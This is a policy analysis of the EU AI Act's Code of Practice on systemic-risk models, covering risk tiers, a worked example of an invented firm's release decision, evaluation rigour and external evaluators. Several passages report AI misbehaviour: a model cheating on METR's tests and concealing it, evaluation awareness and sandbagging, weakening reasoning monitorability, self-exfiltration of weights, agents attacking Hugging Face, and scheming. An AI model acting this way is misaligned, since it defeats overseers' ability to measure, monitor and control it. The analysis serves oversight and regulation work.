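Under a separate security commitment, the company sets a "Security Goal" that names the attackers it intends to keep out (Measure 6.1). These must include outside groups without state backing, which the Code's glossary describes as roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals spending several months and up to €1 million. They must also include insiders, which the glossary defines to include an AI model that copies out its own parameters. Foreign intelligence services don't appear by name, so a company has to plan for them only if it expects them to attack.

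To meet the security goal, the company follows a list of protections in Appendix 4 (Measure 6.2). It has to keep a register of every device that stores the model's parameters, encrypt the parameters, run background checks on staff with access to them, and hire or assign people to test its defences by attacking them. It can replace many of the listed techniques with others that achieve the same objective, and it can introduce protections in stages as the model becomes more capable.

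### A worked example: cyber offence

The company, the model and all the numbers in this example are invented. Corvane, a signatory, is preparing to release a model called Corvane 3. To measure hacking ability, it uses 100 private tasks, each of which would take a skilled professional about a day. Its Framework has four tiers for cyber offence:

| Tier | Tasks completed | Safeguards needed |
|---|---|---|
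| 1 | 0–19 | Terms of use that forbid hacking |
| 2 | 20–49 | Filters and monitoring of accounts |
| 3 | 50–79 | As for Tier 2, with only vetted customers allowed to use the model's advanced hacking functions |
| 4 | 80–100 | No release until Corvane has built and tested stronger safeguards |

The Framework adds a second criterion based on a risk estimate. In any one scenario, the model may add no more than €40 million to expected yearly damage in the EU, after a safety margin.

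**Scenario and tests.** In one of Corvane's scenarios, criminal groups break into hospital networks, encrypt patient records and demand a ransom. Corvane studies past attacks, interviews hospital security staff, and tests a version of the model that has no safeguards and has the tools such groups could plausibly give it. An outside evaluator also runs its own tests. The model completes 44 of the 100 tasks.

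That result falls in Tier 2, and Corvane had planned to launch with filters and monitoring. But its safety margin adds ten tasks to the score, because the testers may have missed some ability and the model will probably improve after launch. This brings the score to 54, so Corvane has to treat the model as Tier 3. Its testers also get past the filters in 30 of 200 attempts, so it can't assume that the filters will stop an organised group.

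**Estimating the damage.** Corvane uses the four quantities from Murray and colleagues' method, and compares the current situation with three ways of releasing the model:

| | Groups | Attempts per group per year | Chance of success | Damage per success | Expected damage per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the model | 50 | 20 | 5% | €1 million | €50 million |
| Model without safeguards | 60 | 30 | 8% | €1.25 million | €180 million |
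| Filters and monitoring | 50 | 25 | 6% | €1 million | €75 million |
| Filters, monitoring and vetting | 50 | 22 | 5.5% | €1 million | €60.5 million |

With filters and monitoring, the model adds an estimated €25 million a year, which is within the limit. Because its estimates are rough, Corvane doubles the increase as a safety margin, and the resulting €50 million exceeds the limit. Corvane therefore can't launch as planned under either criterion.

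**The decision.** Corvane restricts the advanced hacking functions to vetted customers, tests the new arrangement, and repeats the assessment. The model now adds €10.5 million, or €21 million with the margin, and has the safeguards for Tier 3. Corvane finds the cyber risk acceptable in this scenario. It releases the model after reaching the same conclusion for its other scenarios and risks. Corvane must now add a Tier 4 forecast to its Framework, and it estimates a 20% chance of reaching that tier within six months and a 60% chance within a year.

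A small change in one estimate would reverse this result. If the chance of success with vetting were 7% instead of 5.5%, the expected damage would be €77 million, the increase after the margin would be €54 million, and Corvane would have to hold the model back. No expert could confidently distinguish 7% from 5.5%, so a sensible reviewer would probably spend less time on the totals than on the evidence that vetting keeps criminals out.

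### The Model Report

The company explains its decision in a Model Report, which the AI Office should have by the time the model goes on the market (Commitment 7). The central part is a detailed justification for accepting the risks, including the safety margins (Measure 7.2). The company must also state the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. Corvane's might fail if a new tool raised the score to 70 tasks, because with the safety margin, the model would then fall in Tier 4. It might also fail if someone published a trick that reliably defeats the filters.

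Along with the justification, the company reports how it ran and scored each relevant evaluation, how the risk compares with and without safeguards, and what the safeguards can't do (Measure 7.3). It includes at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that a reader can check whether the scores fairly reflect the model's behavior. Random selection stops a company from showing only its best examples, though five are too few to reveal a rare failure. The AI Office can ask for more examples.

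In the report, the company also describes how it intends to develop the model over the next six months, what safeguards it plans to add, and any development that could change the wider risk, such as a much cheaper training method (Measure 7.5).

A company acting in good faith can send the full report up to 15 business days after the deadline if it immediately sends an interim version with its justification for going ahead with the release. The AI Office might therefore get the detailed test results three weeks after the public gets the model. The Code doesn't require the company to wait for the AI Office's approval before releasing the model.

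The public sees much less, because a signatory publishes summaries of its Framework and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks (Measure 10.2), and it can remove sensitive commercial information. Georgetown University's research centre CSET (2025) criticises this because it limits how far outsiders can examine a company's safety practices.

### Who is responsible inside the company

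Under Commitment 8, the company assigns four jobs. Senior managers who run research or products are responsible for the risks their work creates. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors the risk process. In the arrangement the Code suggests, this person can't also run research or products. A board committee or independent body oversees the whole process. An internal auditor or similar function checks that the process works and reports to the board.

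A company that follows this arrangement, as appropriate to its risks, is presumed to have met Measure 8.1, but other arrangements are possible. All of these people need enough staff, money, information and computing power to do their jobs (Measure 8.2).

The company must also promote a "healthy risk culture" (Measure 8.3). The Code's examples include anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, and no retaliation against people who take well-founded concerns to the authorities. A regulator will find culture harder to check than an organisation chart, but culture affects how reliable an assessment is. In the example above, Corvane's result depended on small judgements by its staff, and it would be less reliable if an employee were afraid to say that 5.5% looks optimistic.

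### Relief for similar models and small companies

A company can do less to assess a model that is no more dangerous than an older one, called the safe reference model. The reference model must either have gone through the full process or have reached the market before the Code was published in July 2025. The company must also know the reference model well and have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable (Appendix 2.1).

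The new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for a given risk if it meets three conditions (Appendix 2.2):

- the company foresees no materially different way for the harm to happen
- the new model scores no higher on relevant light benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or minor gains that don't materially increase the risk
- the company knows of no other difference that could materially increase the risk

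Such a model doesn't need independent external evaluators for that risk, before or after release. If it qualifies for every identified risk, the company can also skip the six-monthly updates. The company doesn't have to publish a summary of its Model Report. It still has to assess the model, decide whether the risks are acceptable and send the AI Office a report, which must explain why the model qualifies. If the reference model later loses its status, the company has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

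This relief makes sense for a smaller or cheaper version of an existing model. Its weakness is that a company can use a model from before July 2025 as the reference even though that model never went through the Code's full process, as long as nothing suggests that its risks are unacceptable. This problem should shrink over time, since a new frontier model will usually score higher than a model from early 2025 and so won't qualify for the relief.

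Small and medium-sized companies, and those slightly larger, can put less detail in their Model Reports, give oversight to one board member instead of a committee, and ask the AI Office for help with external evaluation. According to the Code's preamble, they may also be exempt from some reporting commitments. They still need risk tiers and a full assessment, which seems right, because a start-up with few employees can train a model as dangerous as a large company's.

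### Who decides how much risk is acceptable?

Corvane chose its own tests, tiers, safety margin and damage limit. If it had set the limit at €60 million and started Tier 3 at 60 tasks, it could have released the model with filters and monitoring alone. The Code sets no figure that would have prevented this, and a company whose competitor is about to launch has a reason to choose the looser numbers. CSET reports that assessments of frontier companies found that almost none had defined acceptable risk, which left them free to decide what was acceptable at the moment of release.

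*Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a preprint on certifying AI systems, extends the complaint to AI regulation in general, arguing that no major framework specifies acceptable risk in measurable terms or how to verify that a company has kept to such a limit. That is true of the Code. Signatories must make their risk tiers measurable, but a test score can't establish how many successful attacks on hospitals a society should tolerate in return for a useful product.

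In the Code's defense, it at least makes a company commit to its risk tiers in advance, which is a real improvement on having no limit. But CSET overstates the benefit when it argues that predefined tiers stop providers from adjusting their tolerance just before they release a model. A company can update its Framework, and the Code contains no rule against moving a tier after a disappointing test. The company would have to record the change and its reasons in a changelog and send the new version to the AI Office within five business days.

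The Code mainly requires the company to justify its choices in writing to a regulator. The company must explain in its Framework how its criteria ensure that risks are acceptable, and then defend its decision for each model in the Model Report. The Commission doesn't have to accept a signatory's explanation, and can still find its limit too generous under Article 55, because the Code gives signatories no presumption of conformity. CSET and *Regulating AI Agents* both describe adherence as bringing one.

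This kind of scrutiny should work well against careless or inconsistent reasoning. The AI Office receives documents from several competing companies, so it can ask why one requires vetted access when another requires only filters for the same level of hacking ability. Signatories have also promised that their Framework will be "state-of-the-art", which the glossary defines as going beyond what providers commonly accept. A company with far weaker tiers than its rivals would struggle to meet that standard.

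Comparing companies works less well if all of them are too tolerant of risk, because there is then no fixed standard to compare them against. The AI Office may also read the full justification only after release, and it needs experts to challenge that justification. In a statement reproduced in *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), the chairs of the safety chapter called for 100 staff in the AI Office's safety unit and 200 for implementing the Act as a whole. A year later, the whole office had 145 staff.

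Some Frameworks also contain "marginal-risk" clauses, which let a company change its safety approach if a competitor releases a capable but potentially unsafe model. The argument for them is that holding back achieves little once the public can get the same dangerous ability elsewhere. When the signatories' taskforce discussed these clauses in July 2026, the AI Office stressed that companies should use them only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026). The clauses are hard to reconcile with Measure 4.2, which makes no exception for what competitors do. If each company can relax its risk limit because another has done so, the least careful company could end up setting the level of risk for everyone.

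A company can also produce all the right documents without making its model safe. METR's template has the expected parts, including tiers, safety margins and a rule to proceed only when the risk is acceptable. Yet METR warned that it didn't believe the template would reduce risks to acceptable levels, and that it might not fully comply with the Code. A template with blanks can hardly be enough by itself, and METR wasn't judging the Code itself.

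The regulator could set the limit instead. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) argued, about a draft of the Code, that naming an unacceptable level "sharpens the debate" and forces people to decide how much risk they will accept. The final Code doesn't require companies to label any tier unacceptable. It probably should have, because that would at least have made their limits easy to compare. A common numerical limit is harder to defend for now. Murray and colleagues hope that regulators will eventually set thresholds in terms of expected harm, but with estimates as rough as theirs, two honest companies could disagree about whether the same model exceeds the limit.

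## What makes a model evaluation adequate?

In the Corvane example, the company based its decision on a score of 44 tasks out of 100. If the testers had got that score badly wrong, the error would have carried through to the release, however carefully the company compared the score with the risk tiers. So it matters what the law accepts as a proper test.

Article 55(1)(a) calls for "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" and requires adversarial testing to identify and mitigate systemic risks. A company could run hundreds of general-knowledge benchmarks without serving that purpose if none were relevant to weapons or loss of control.

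"Standardised" and "state of the art" are also hard to satisfy together. A protocol becomes standardised once enough people have agreed on it, which usually takes years, while testing methods for AI models change every few months.

### Which standards exist

In late 2026 there is still no harmonised standard for evaluating general-purpose models, although the Act provides for one. Under Article 40, standards should help ensure that both general-purpose models and high-risk systems meet their obligations (*Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*, a copy of the provision on the website EU AI Act). But the European Commission says the standards now in preparation deal specifically with high-risk systems. It has asked for them in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity.

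Even those standards are late. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC (2025), the European bodies that write them, adopted an "exceptional package of measures" to have them available by the last quarter of 2026. One measure was a small group to finish six of the most delayed drafts. After a standard is published, the Commission has to review it and list it in the EU's Official Journal before complying with it gives companies a presumption of conformity.

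For general-purpose models, the Commission has decided to try out the Code first. Bertuzzi (2025) reported for the regulatory news service MLex that this could leave companies without legal certainty until at least 2030. That is a real drawback, but waiting is probably right, because a standard that fixed the testing methods of 2025 could easily have been out of date within a year.

Some work on common methods has started in cybersecurity. ITPro's *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment* describes two consulting firms and France's national testing laboratory working together for the AI Office. The group aims to standardise adversarial testing and evaluations of hacking ability. Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start because testers can clearly tell whether an attack has succeeded. ITPro suggests that the project could lead to mandatory audits before release,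 but Article 55 doesn't require them and a contract with consultants can't add that requirement.

The Act also applies a different criterion to high-risk systems. In its request to the standards bodies, the European Commission refers to the "generally acknowledged state of the art". Article 55 omits the words "generally acknowledged", and the Code's definition of the state of the art goes beyond what providers commonly accept. A signatory with a systemic-risk model may therefore have to use methods that are still in dispute, while a company selling a high-risk system such as hiring software can rely on methods that its field agrees on.

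### What counts as a rigorous test

Measure 3.2 of the Code lets signatories choose any evaluation method that suits the model and the risk. Samwald and colleagues give examples. Testers can set the model questions or practical tasks, or attack it to see what it can be made to do. They can run a human uplift study, which compares people who have the model's help with people who don't. They can also study "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately train to have a dangerous trait. Where the real questions would be classified, as with some weapons, testers can use substitutes. Some of the testing must be open-ended, to look for behaviour that nobody predicted, as a later section discusses.

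Appendix 3.1 requires the evaluations in a full assessment to have "high scientific and technical rigour". The glossary breaks this down into internal validity, external validity and reproducibility.

Internal validity means that the result is as accurate as scientifically possible in the test setting. A company might show this by using large enough samples, keeping test questions out of the training data, repeating the test under different conditions, and reading what the model did as well as its score.

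Sample size matters even in the Corvane example. If the 100 tasks are a random sample of similar hacking tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the model's true success rate is roughly:

0.44 ± 1.96 × √(0.44 × 0.56 / 100) = 0.34 to 0.54

Corvane's Tier 3 starts at 50 tasks, so the test by itself can't show whether the model belongs in Tier 2 or Tier 3. With 400 tasks and the same success rate, the interval would be 39% to 49%, entirely within Tier 2. With 100 tasks, sampling error alone uses up Corvane's ten-task safety margin, leaving no room for ability the test missed or for later improvement.

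Small samples are even worse at finding rare behaviour. If a model does something dangerous in one run out of 1,000, there is a 90% chance that the behaviour won't appear in 100 runs. A clean result in 100 runs is compatible with a true rate of almost 3%.

The Code doesn't require any of these statistics, since the glossary gives them only as examples of how a company may show internal validity. A company could leave confidence intervals out of its Model Report and argue that it had shown validity another way. It's hard to think of a good reason to do so, because an interval like the one above takes a minute to calculate.

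External validity means that the result is a usable guide to how the model behaves outside the test. A signatory may show this by documenting the test environment, how varied it is, and how it differs from the real world. This requirement is weaker than it sounds, because a signatory can record that a simulated hospital network has no security staff watching it without estimating how much those staff would have changed the result.

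An evaluation must be reproducible, meaning that other people can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. The company can have its work peer-reviewed, let an independent group repeat it, or give the materials securely to the AI Office. Unlike full publication, the last option keeps test questions off the internet, so the next model is less likely to learn them in training.

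### How weak elicitation hides a danger

A model's score depends heavily on how hard testers try to draw out its capabilities. Appendix 3.2 requires "at least a state-of-the-art level" of elicitation, which can mean giving the model more computing time, better prompts, additional tools or further training. At a minimum, testers must match what the attackers in the company's risk scenarios could get the model to do. They must match the way customers are likely to use the model, including any software that the company knows other developers have built around similar models. They must also minimise the risk of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms.

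Suppose three teams test the invented Corvane 3 on the same 100 hacking tasks. Only the last team uses the setup from the earlier example:

| How the team tests the model | Tasks completed | Score with ten-task margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public version, no tools | 8 | 18 | Tier 1 |
| Safeguards removed, no tools | 22 | 32 | Tier 2 |
| Safeguards removed, hacking tools added | 44 | 54 | Tier 3 |

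Based on the first team's result, Corvane could release the model with only terms of use that forbid hacking. Every number in that team's report would be true, but the model would have the same skills as in the third row. The second team's result may be more misleading, because removing the safeguards makes the test look thorough.

The number of attempts matters as well. If the model succeeds at a task with probability *p* on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in *k* attempts is:

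1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If a model has a 10% chance of success per attempt, ten independent attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success. The real figure would usually be lower, because a model often fails repeatedly for the same reason. Still, a criminal can keep trying and can see when a break-in has worked, so a test that allows one attempt per task will understate what the criminal can do.

Testers also have to decide how to score a model's refusal to do a task. Counting refusals as failures can make the model look less capable than it is. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted them as successes in capability tests of its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on the assumption that the model could have done the tasks. This is the cautious choice, since it will sometimes overstate the danger but won't mistake a refusal for inability. Under the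 Code, testing teams should also have access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, which ought to refuse much less often.

The instruction to match the attackers is still hard to follow because testers have to guess who the attackers are, and attackers may have months to work on a model that the testers had for weeks. If the model's parameters are public, testers should assume that attackers will retrain it, and should retrain it themselves.

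### Testing the safeguards

The safeguards need testing too, and Appendix 3.3 requires the tests to include "adversarial pressure", such as prompts designed to make the model break its rules or further training to remove those rules.

The percentage of attacks that filters stop can be misleading. Corvane's testers got past its filters in 30 of 200 attempts, so the filters stopped 85% of attacks. By the same formula as before, someone who makes ten independent attempts has an 80% chance of getting through at least once. The filters therefore do little to stop a persistent attacker unless the company notices the failed attempts and closes the account. A sensible test would cover the filters and the account monitoring together, and count how many attempts a real attacker could make before the account is closed.

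### Staff, time and access

Appendix 3.4 covers who does the testing and what they need. A team must combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk. For example, a team testing for biological weapons risk needs someone who understands biology. The Code suggests that testers hold a doctorate or have equivalent research experience, have developed a recognised evaluation method, or have three years of relevant work experience.

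The team needs adequate access to the model. Depending on the test, this can include the model's internal activity and its chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before answering. The team also needs enough computing power to repeat long tests, and engineers who can find software bugs that lower the scores. These conditions also apply to the outside evaluators discussed in the next section.

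Under the Code, at least 20 business days is an appropriate amount of time to evaluate a model for most systemic risks and with most methods. That is four weeks, which is not long to design a new test, run it and understand the results. But a company that spent only a weekend testing for biological weapons risks would have trouble defending that to the AI Office, whereas without the figure it might have argued that the time was "adequate".

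### Do the tests measure what they claim to?

A company could follow all of this and still get a number it can't interpret. The clearest recent case is GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that METR (2026) tested in June 2026. OpenAI gave METR the final model, a "railfree" version, and access to the raw chain of thought, which is close to the access the Code describes.

METR was trying to measure the model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test had over 100 coding tasks, which take people anywhere from a few minutes to a day.

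The model cheated often. By cheating, METR means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids, instead of solving the problem. It detected a higher rate than for any public model it had tested with the same basic setup. The estimate then depended almost entirely on how METR scored those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
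|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate, which is why the interval is very wide. METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement.

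Each treatment can be defended. A model that cheats hasn't shown it can do the task, so it seems natural to score the attempt as a failure. But finding and exploiting a flaw in the test environment takes skill, and for some risks that skill is what the testers should worry about. METR also thinks the wording of the instructions can affect how much a model cheats, so part of the result may be due to the test.

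METR still judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. Because its own test was inconclusive, it relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. This was reasonable, but it would be a poor way to detect a model that broke with the trend.

The Code would not have resolved the problem, because no rule specifies how to score cheating. A signatory must tell the AI Office how it scored its evaluations, so the regulator would at least learn that cheating counted as failure. But if a company had set a risk tier at 40 hours, its choice of scoring could determine whether the model was above or below it.

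Another problem is **evaluation awareness**. A model that recognises it is being tested may behave better than it would in ordinary use, or do worse at a task to hide its ability. The Code's definition of deception includes a model that detects an evaluation and underperforms. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deceptive behaviour, studied one OpenAI training run in which the rate of evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%.

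A model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour. Suppose, though, that a model misbehaves in 5% of cases when it doesn't suspect a test, and never when it does. If it suspects a test in 2% of cases, testers would measure a misbehaviour rate of 4.9%. If it suspects one in 20.6% of cases, they would measure about 4.0%. A decent safety margin would cover an error of a fifth. But this calculation assumes that the model is equally likely to suspect a test in every case. If it is most suspicious in the scenarios that look most dangerous, which seems at least as likely, the error could be very large in the cases that matter.

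Testers can try to detect awareness by reading the model's chain of thought. The Code lists reasoning traces as a way to show internal validity, provided that evaluators can read them and that they represent the model's "inner workings". That condition is getting harder to meet. According to Martino Lena, OpenAI reported in its September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra (the safety document published with the model) that monitoring the model's reasoning had become harder and less reliable. OpenAI released the model anyway, treating its underlying alignment, meaning how far its aims match what people want, as the main safeguard. It said that it would not accept any further decline in its ability to monitor the model's reasoning.

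OpenAI's position may be defensible, but it is somewhat circular. Reading a model's reasoning is one of the better ways to check whether the model is aligned, so a company that loses some of that ability also has weaker evidence of alignment, the safeguard it is relying on instead.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly, and OpenAI caught and reported it. METR took some reassurance from this, because it suggests that OpenAI would also have caught worse tendencies. But METR says it could become more concerned if a future model shows much less misbehaviour, because the model may have learned to avoid detection. METR doesn't think that ordinary testing before release can determine whether such a model behaves better or just hides its misbehaviour better, since this needs deep access to the company's internal systems.

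In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control, says it is very difficult to know whether results mean much outside the specific settings of the test. Anka Reuel, a researcher at Stanford, says that nobody has worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI effectively, and that results get less accurate as testers move from single models to groups of AI agents. Reuel was one of the vice-chairs who wrote the Code's safety chapter. She helped to write "high scientific and technical rigour" into the rules, but doesn't think the field has reached that standard.

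### Can a law require a science that doesn't exist yet?

This leads to a serious objection to Article 55(1)(a). The provision requires standardised protocols, but none exist, and the Code requires signatories to ensure external validity, which leading evaluators say they can't do. According to the objection, companies can't fulfil these duties, so in practice they will do whatever the AI Office happens to accept, and will find out what that is when they face a fine. A legal duty to evaluate may also mislead the public into thinking that someone has shown the model is safe.

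The usual reply is that "state of the art" is a relative standard. It requires a company to test as well as anyone currently can, even if the results are inconclusive. The duty becomes stricter as methods improve, without any amendment to the Act. The Code's preamble also invokes the precautionary principle for risks that scientists can't yet fully assess, and the safety margin must allow for the possibility that tests missed some of a model's ability. A company should therefore be more careful about what it concludes from poor tests.

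The reply is right on the narrow legal point that a regulator can recognise a bad test even when the science is immature. The AI Office doesn't need a settled theory of evaluation to reject the test in the first row of the table above, in which the testers left the safeguards on and gave a model being tested for hacking no hacking tools. The Code's minimum requirements already rule out such a test, and any fair reading of Article 55 would rule it out for a company that hasn't signed the Code.

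The reply is less convincing about safety, because it accounts for improvements in testing but not in the models themselves. The evidence from 2026 suggests that the models are improving faster. METR got usable figures from its coding tasks for earlier models but couldn't get a robust one for GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitoring the reasoning of OpenAI's newest model has also become less reliable. Companies could keep meeting the duty while the state of the art in testing advanced every year but gave regulators less and less information about the most capable models.

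Someone also has to determine what the state of the art is. The European Commission's *Call for participants* of 27 November 2026 invited experts to an online workshop in January 2027 on "embedded evaluations", in which outside evaluators get employee-like access to a company over an extended period. The workshop is partly meant for exchanging views on the current state of the art in conducting them. The AI Office deserves credit for asking experts, and this is how the duty is supposed to become stricter. Embedded evaluators could have the deep access that METR says is missing from ordinary pre-release testing. If experts come to regard embedded evaluations as the forefront of the field, short pre-release tests may no longer be enough for a signatory that relies only on them. Nobody can say when that will happen, and the AI Office was still collecting opinions nearly four months after its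 enforcement powers began.

For now, companies largely define good testing themselves. Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office publish a list of the points where a company has to make a judgement that science can't settle, such as how to score refusals. Companies would have to disclose and justify their choice at each point. She underrates the Code, which already requires signatories to describe their scoring and record why they chose a particular method. But a common list would let the AI Office compare companies' choices, and it would take little effort. How to treat cheating should be near the top of the list, because that choice moved METR's estimate from 11 hours to more than 270.

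## Who may check a provider's evaluations from outside?

A company that scores its own tests also decides how to treat refusals and cheating, and it has an interest in the result. An outside evaluator can decide differently, or show how much the decision affects the result, as METR did with its three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Article 55 doesn't require companies to use outside evaluators.

The Act's preamble mentions both internal and independent external testing, "as appropriate". Appendix 3.5 of the Code firmly requires external evaluators, but it applies only to signatories. Meta, which has not signed, could do all its testing in-house and argue that this is adequate, though the Commission might disagree.

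The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October 2026, describes the involvement of external evaluators as a "key element" set out in Article 55(1)(b), but that provision only requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The Commission may be signalling that it will expect outside testing from every provider. A provider that has not signed the Code of Practice would have a decent argument against that, based on the wording of the Act.

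### When a signatory needs outside evaluators

With two exceptions, Appendix 3.5 requires outside evaluators as well as the provider's own staff to test the model. This requirement applies to each systemic risk separately, so a specialist in biological weapons can't also cover cyber offence without expertise in it.

The Code of Practice lets a company go without independent external evaluators in two cases. The first is when its model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with an older reference model for the risk in question. The second is when the company fails to find a qualified evaluator despite searching early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notifying the evaluators it identified. In the second case, the company must allow for the additional uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

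Corvane, for instance, doubled its estimated increase of €10.5 million as a safety margin and stayed under its €40 million limit. Suppose it had found no outside evaluator and therefore wanted a wider margin. It could still release the model if it tripled the estimate to €31.5 million, but not if it quadrupled it to €42 million. The Code doesn't say how much wider the margin should be, so Corvane would choose.

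Some exception of this kind is necessary, because there are few evaluators. Suppose ten companies each release two models a year that need outside testing for the four risks the Code names. That makes 80 evaluations a year, each taking perhaps four weeks, and only some organisations can test for biological weapons risks. But the exception also gives companies a reason to search half-heartedly. The AI Office can easily check how long a public call was open, but it would find it much harder to tell whether a company rejected a good candidate for asking for too much access.

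### What outside evaluators must get

The provider must apply the same standard to outside evaluators as to its own testing teams when giving them access, time and other resources. Outside evaluators should also get information such as relevant training data and earlier test results when they need it for a test.

The company may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of an outside evaluator's test runs without the evaluator's express permission. Otherwise it could learn the test questions and train its next model on them, which would make the test useless.

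Samwald and colleagues require outside evaluators to have expertise in the risk, experience evaluating models, and suitable information security, and to protect any confidential information they need. The Code's protections against insiders also apply to them, so those who might get access to unreleased model parameters must pass background checks.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) argues that outside evaluators often get limited access, information and time, which makes their results less rigorous. It also criticises the Code for requiring "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice. This criticism is a little harsh, since Appendix 3.4 lists several kinds of access, but the list applies only "as appropriate", and the company first judges what is appropriate. If an evaluator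 refuses the job because it wants more access, the company might then choose a less demanding evaluator or rely on the second exception.

### How the AI Office would score independence

Appendix 3.5 sets out what makes an evaluator qualified but not what makes one independent. The AI Office has been developing a system to score evaluators on both. In June 2026 it invited experts to a workshop on the subject and selected 20 organisations for their record in evaluating models or their work on AI governance. Experts from 19 of them took part online on 15 July.

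The AI Office presented a proposal with two sets of criteria. To be qualified, an evaluator needs expertise in the risk and the skills to test for it. To be independent, it must be free of the provider's influence in three respects, which the Office calls managerial, financial and operational. For example, a provider that appoints the evaluator's directors would have managerial influence, and one that supplies most of its income would have financial influence. A provider that decides which tests the evaluator runs would have operational influence. (These examples are illustrations, not the Office's scoring rules.)

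The European Commission reports that the proposal got positive feedback, along with questions and concerns. Participants asked for the scoring system to be clarified and suggested ways to score financial and managerial independence. The AI Office answered at the workshop and in a written report of 21 October, which it describes as its current view and subject to change. The criteria apply to evaluators that providers hire. According to the Commission's invitation, they don't cover the Scientific Panel or experts whom the Commission may appoint under Article 92(3).

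Participants understandably focused on money and management, which are the hardest parts to score. Almost every evaluator experienced enough to qualify gained that experience by working with the companies it tests, and many of its staff will have worked for one of them. A strict standard could exclude most of the people who can do the work. It would also make the second exception easier to use, because a company could more often truthfully say that it had found no qualified evaluator. A lenient standard would officially approve evaluators who depend on their clients.

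A score for an evaluator's independence works better than a pass or fail, provided the AI Office uses it. If a company relies on an evaluator with a low score for financial independence, the Office could require a wider safety margin or ask for a second evaluator. The company would also no longer be the only one judging whether its evaluator is independent.

### Working inside the company

Even a fully independent evaluator usually sees only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late and too narrow. A company may use a model internally for months before releasing it, and in that time a misaligned model could do damage, for instance by tampering with its successor's training. Much of the risk also depends on things outside the model, such as whether the company's monitoring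 covers all the places where staff use it. Apollo cites the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo says a test of the final version couldn't have caught that problem because it arose much earlier in development.

Embedded evaluation is meant to fill this gap by giving evaluators employee-like access to a company's internal models, systems, staff and documents. Three proposals appeared within two weeks in September 2026, each with a different emphasis.

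*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, recommends continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear procedure for escalating serious findings. The assessments should cover how the company monitors its own AI agents, what those agents are permitted to do, and whether its models are aligned. GovAI also argues that working inside the company can be safer as well as deeper, because evaluators can work under the company's stronger security controls. The paper's authors include Anka Reuel and Markus Anderljung, another vice-chair from the Code's safety chapter.

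Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) organises evaluations around a company's own safety claims. Evaluators try to verify or disprove each claim and then report publicly. Apollo focuses on scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer. Readers get a clear result for each claim, but evaluators may miss a danger that the company has made no claim about.

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) proposes the strictest rules on evaluators' independence. The Forum is a network of evaluation groups, and more than 100 people initially signed its open letter, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Under the proposed rules, an AI company shouldn't own or govern an evaluator, have other significant business with it, or make any payment depend on the evaluator's findings. The evaluator should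 keep full editorial control and be able to speak directly to the company's board. It should also be protected from retaliation for unflattering conclusions, including lawsuits and the loss of funding. The Forum wants companies to host several evaluators and let them say where they disagree.

Some of the letter's signatories run organisations that would do this work, so they would benefit from more of it. Their conditions still deserve consideration, because most would make the evaluators' work harder for providers to control, not just better paid.

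The AI Office's workshop in January 2027 will take up many of the same issues. The European Commission's questions include:

- whether embedded evaluators need extra qualifications, and whether a regulator should grade them
- how to take account of an evaluator's confidential work when judging its record
- which internal models, data, logs and incident records they should see, and for how long
- how to widen the scope of an assessment partway through, and who settles disputes about it
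- on what grounds a company may redact or delay a report, and whether the report should show what is missing

The Commission also mentions cooling-off periods and the rotation of individual evaluators. These matter more for embedded evaluation than for ordinary testing. People who spend a year alongside a company's engineers will understand its systems much better, but they may also start to see problems the way the engineers do, or hope for a job there.

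### What the companies promised and what they offered

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to host embedded evaluators with employee-level access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Both companies, along with Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI, then endorsed working with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" in a voluntary document that President Trump presented at the White House, NPR reported.

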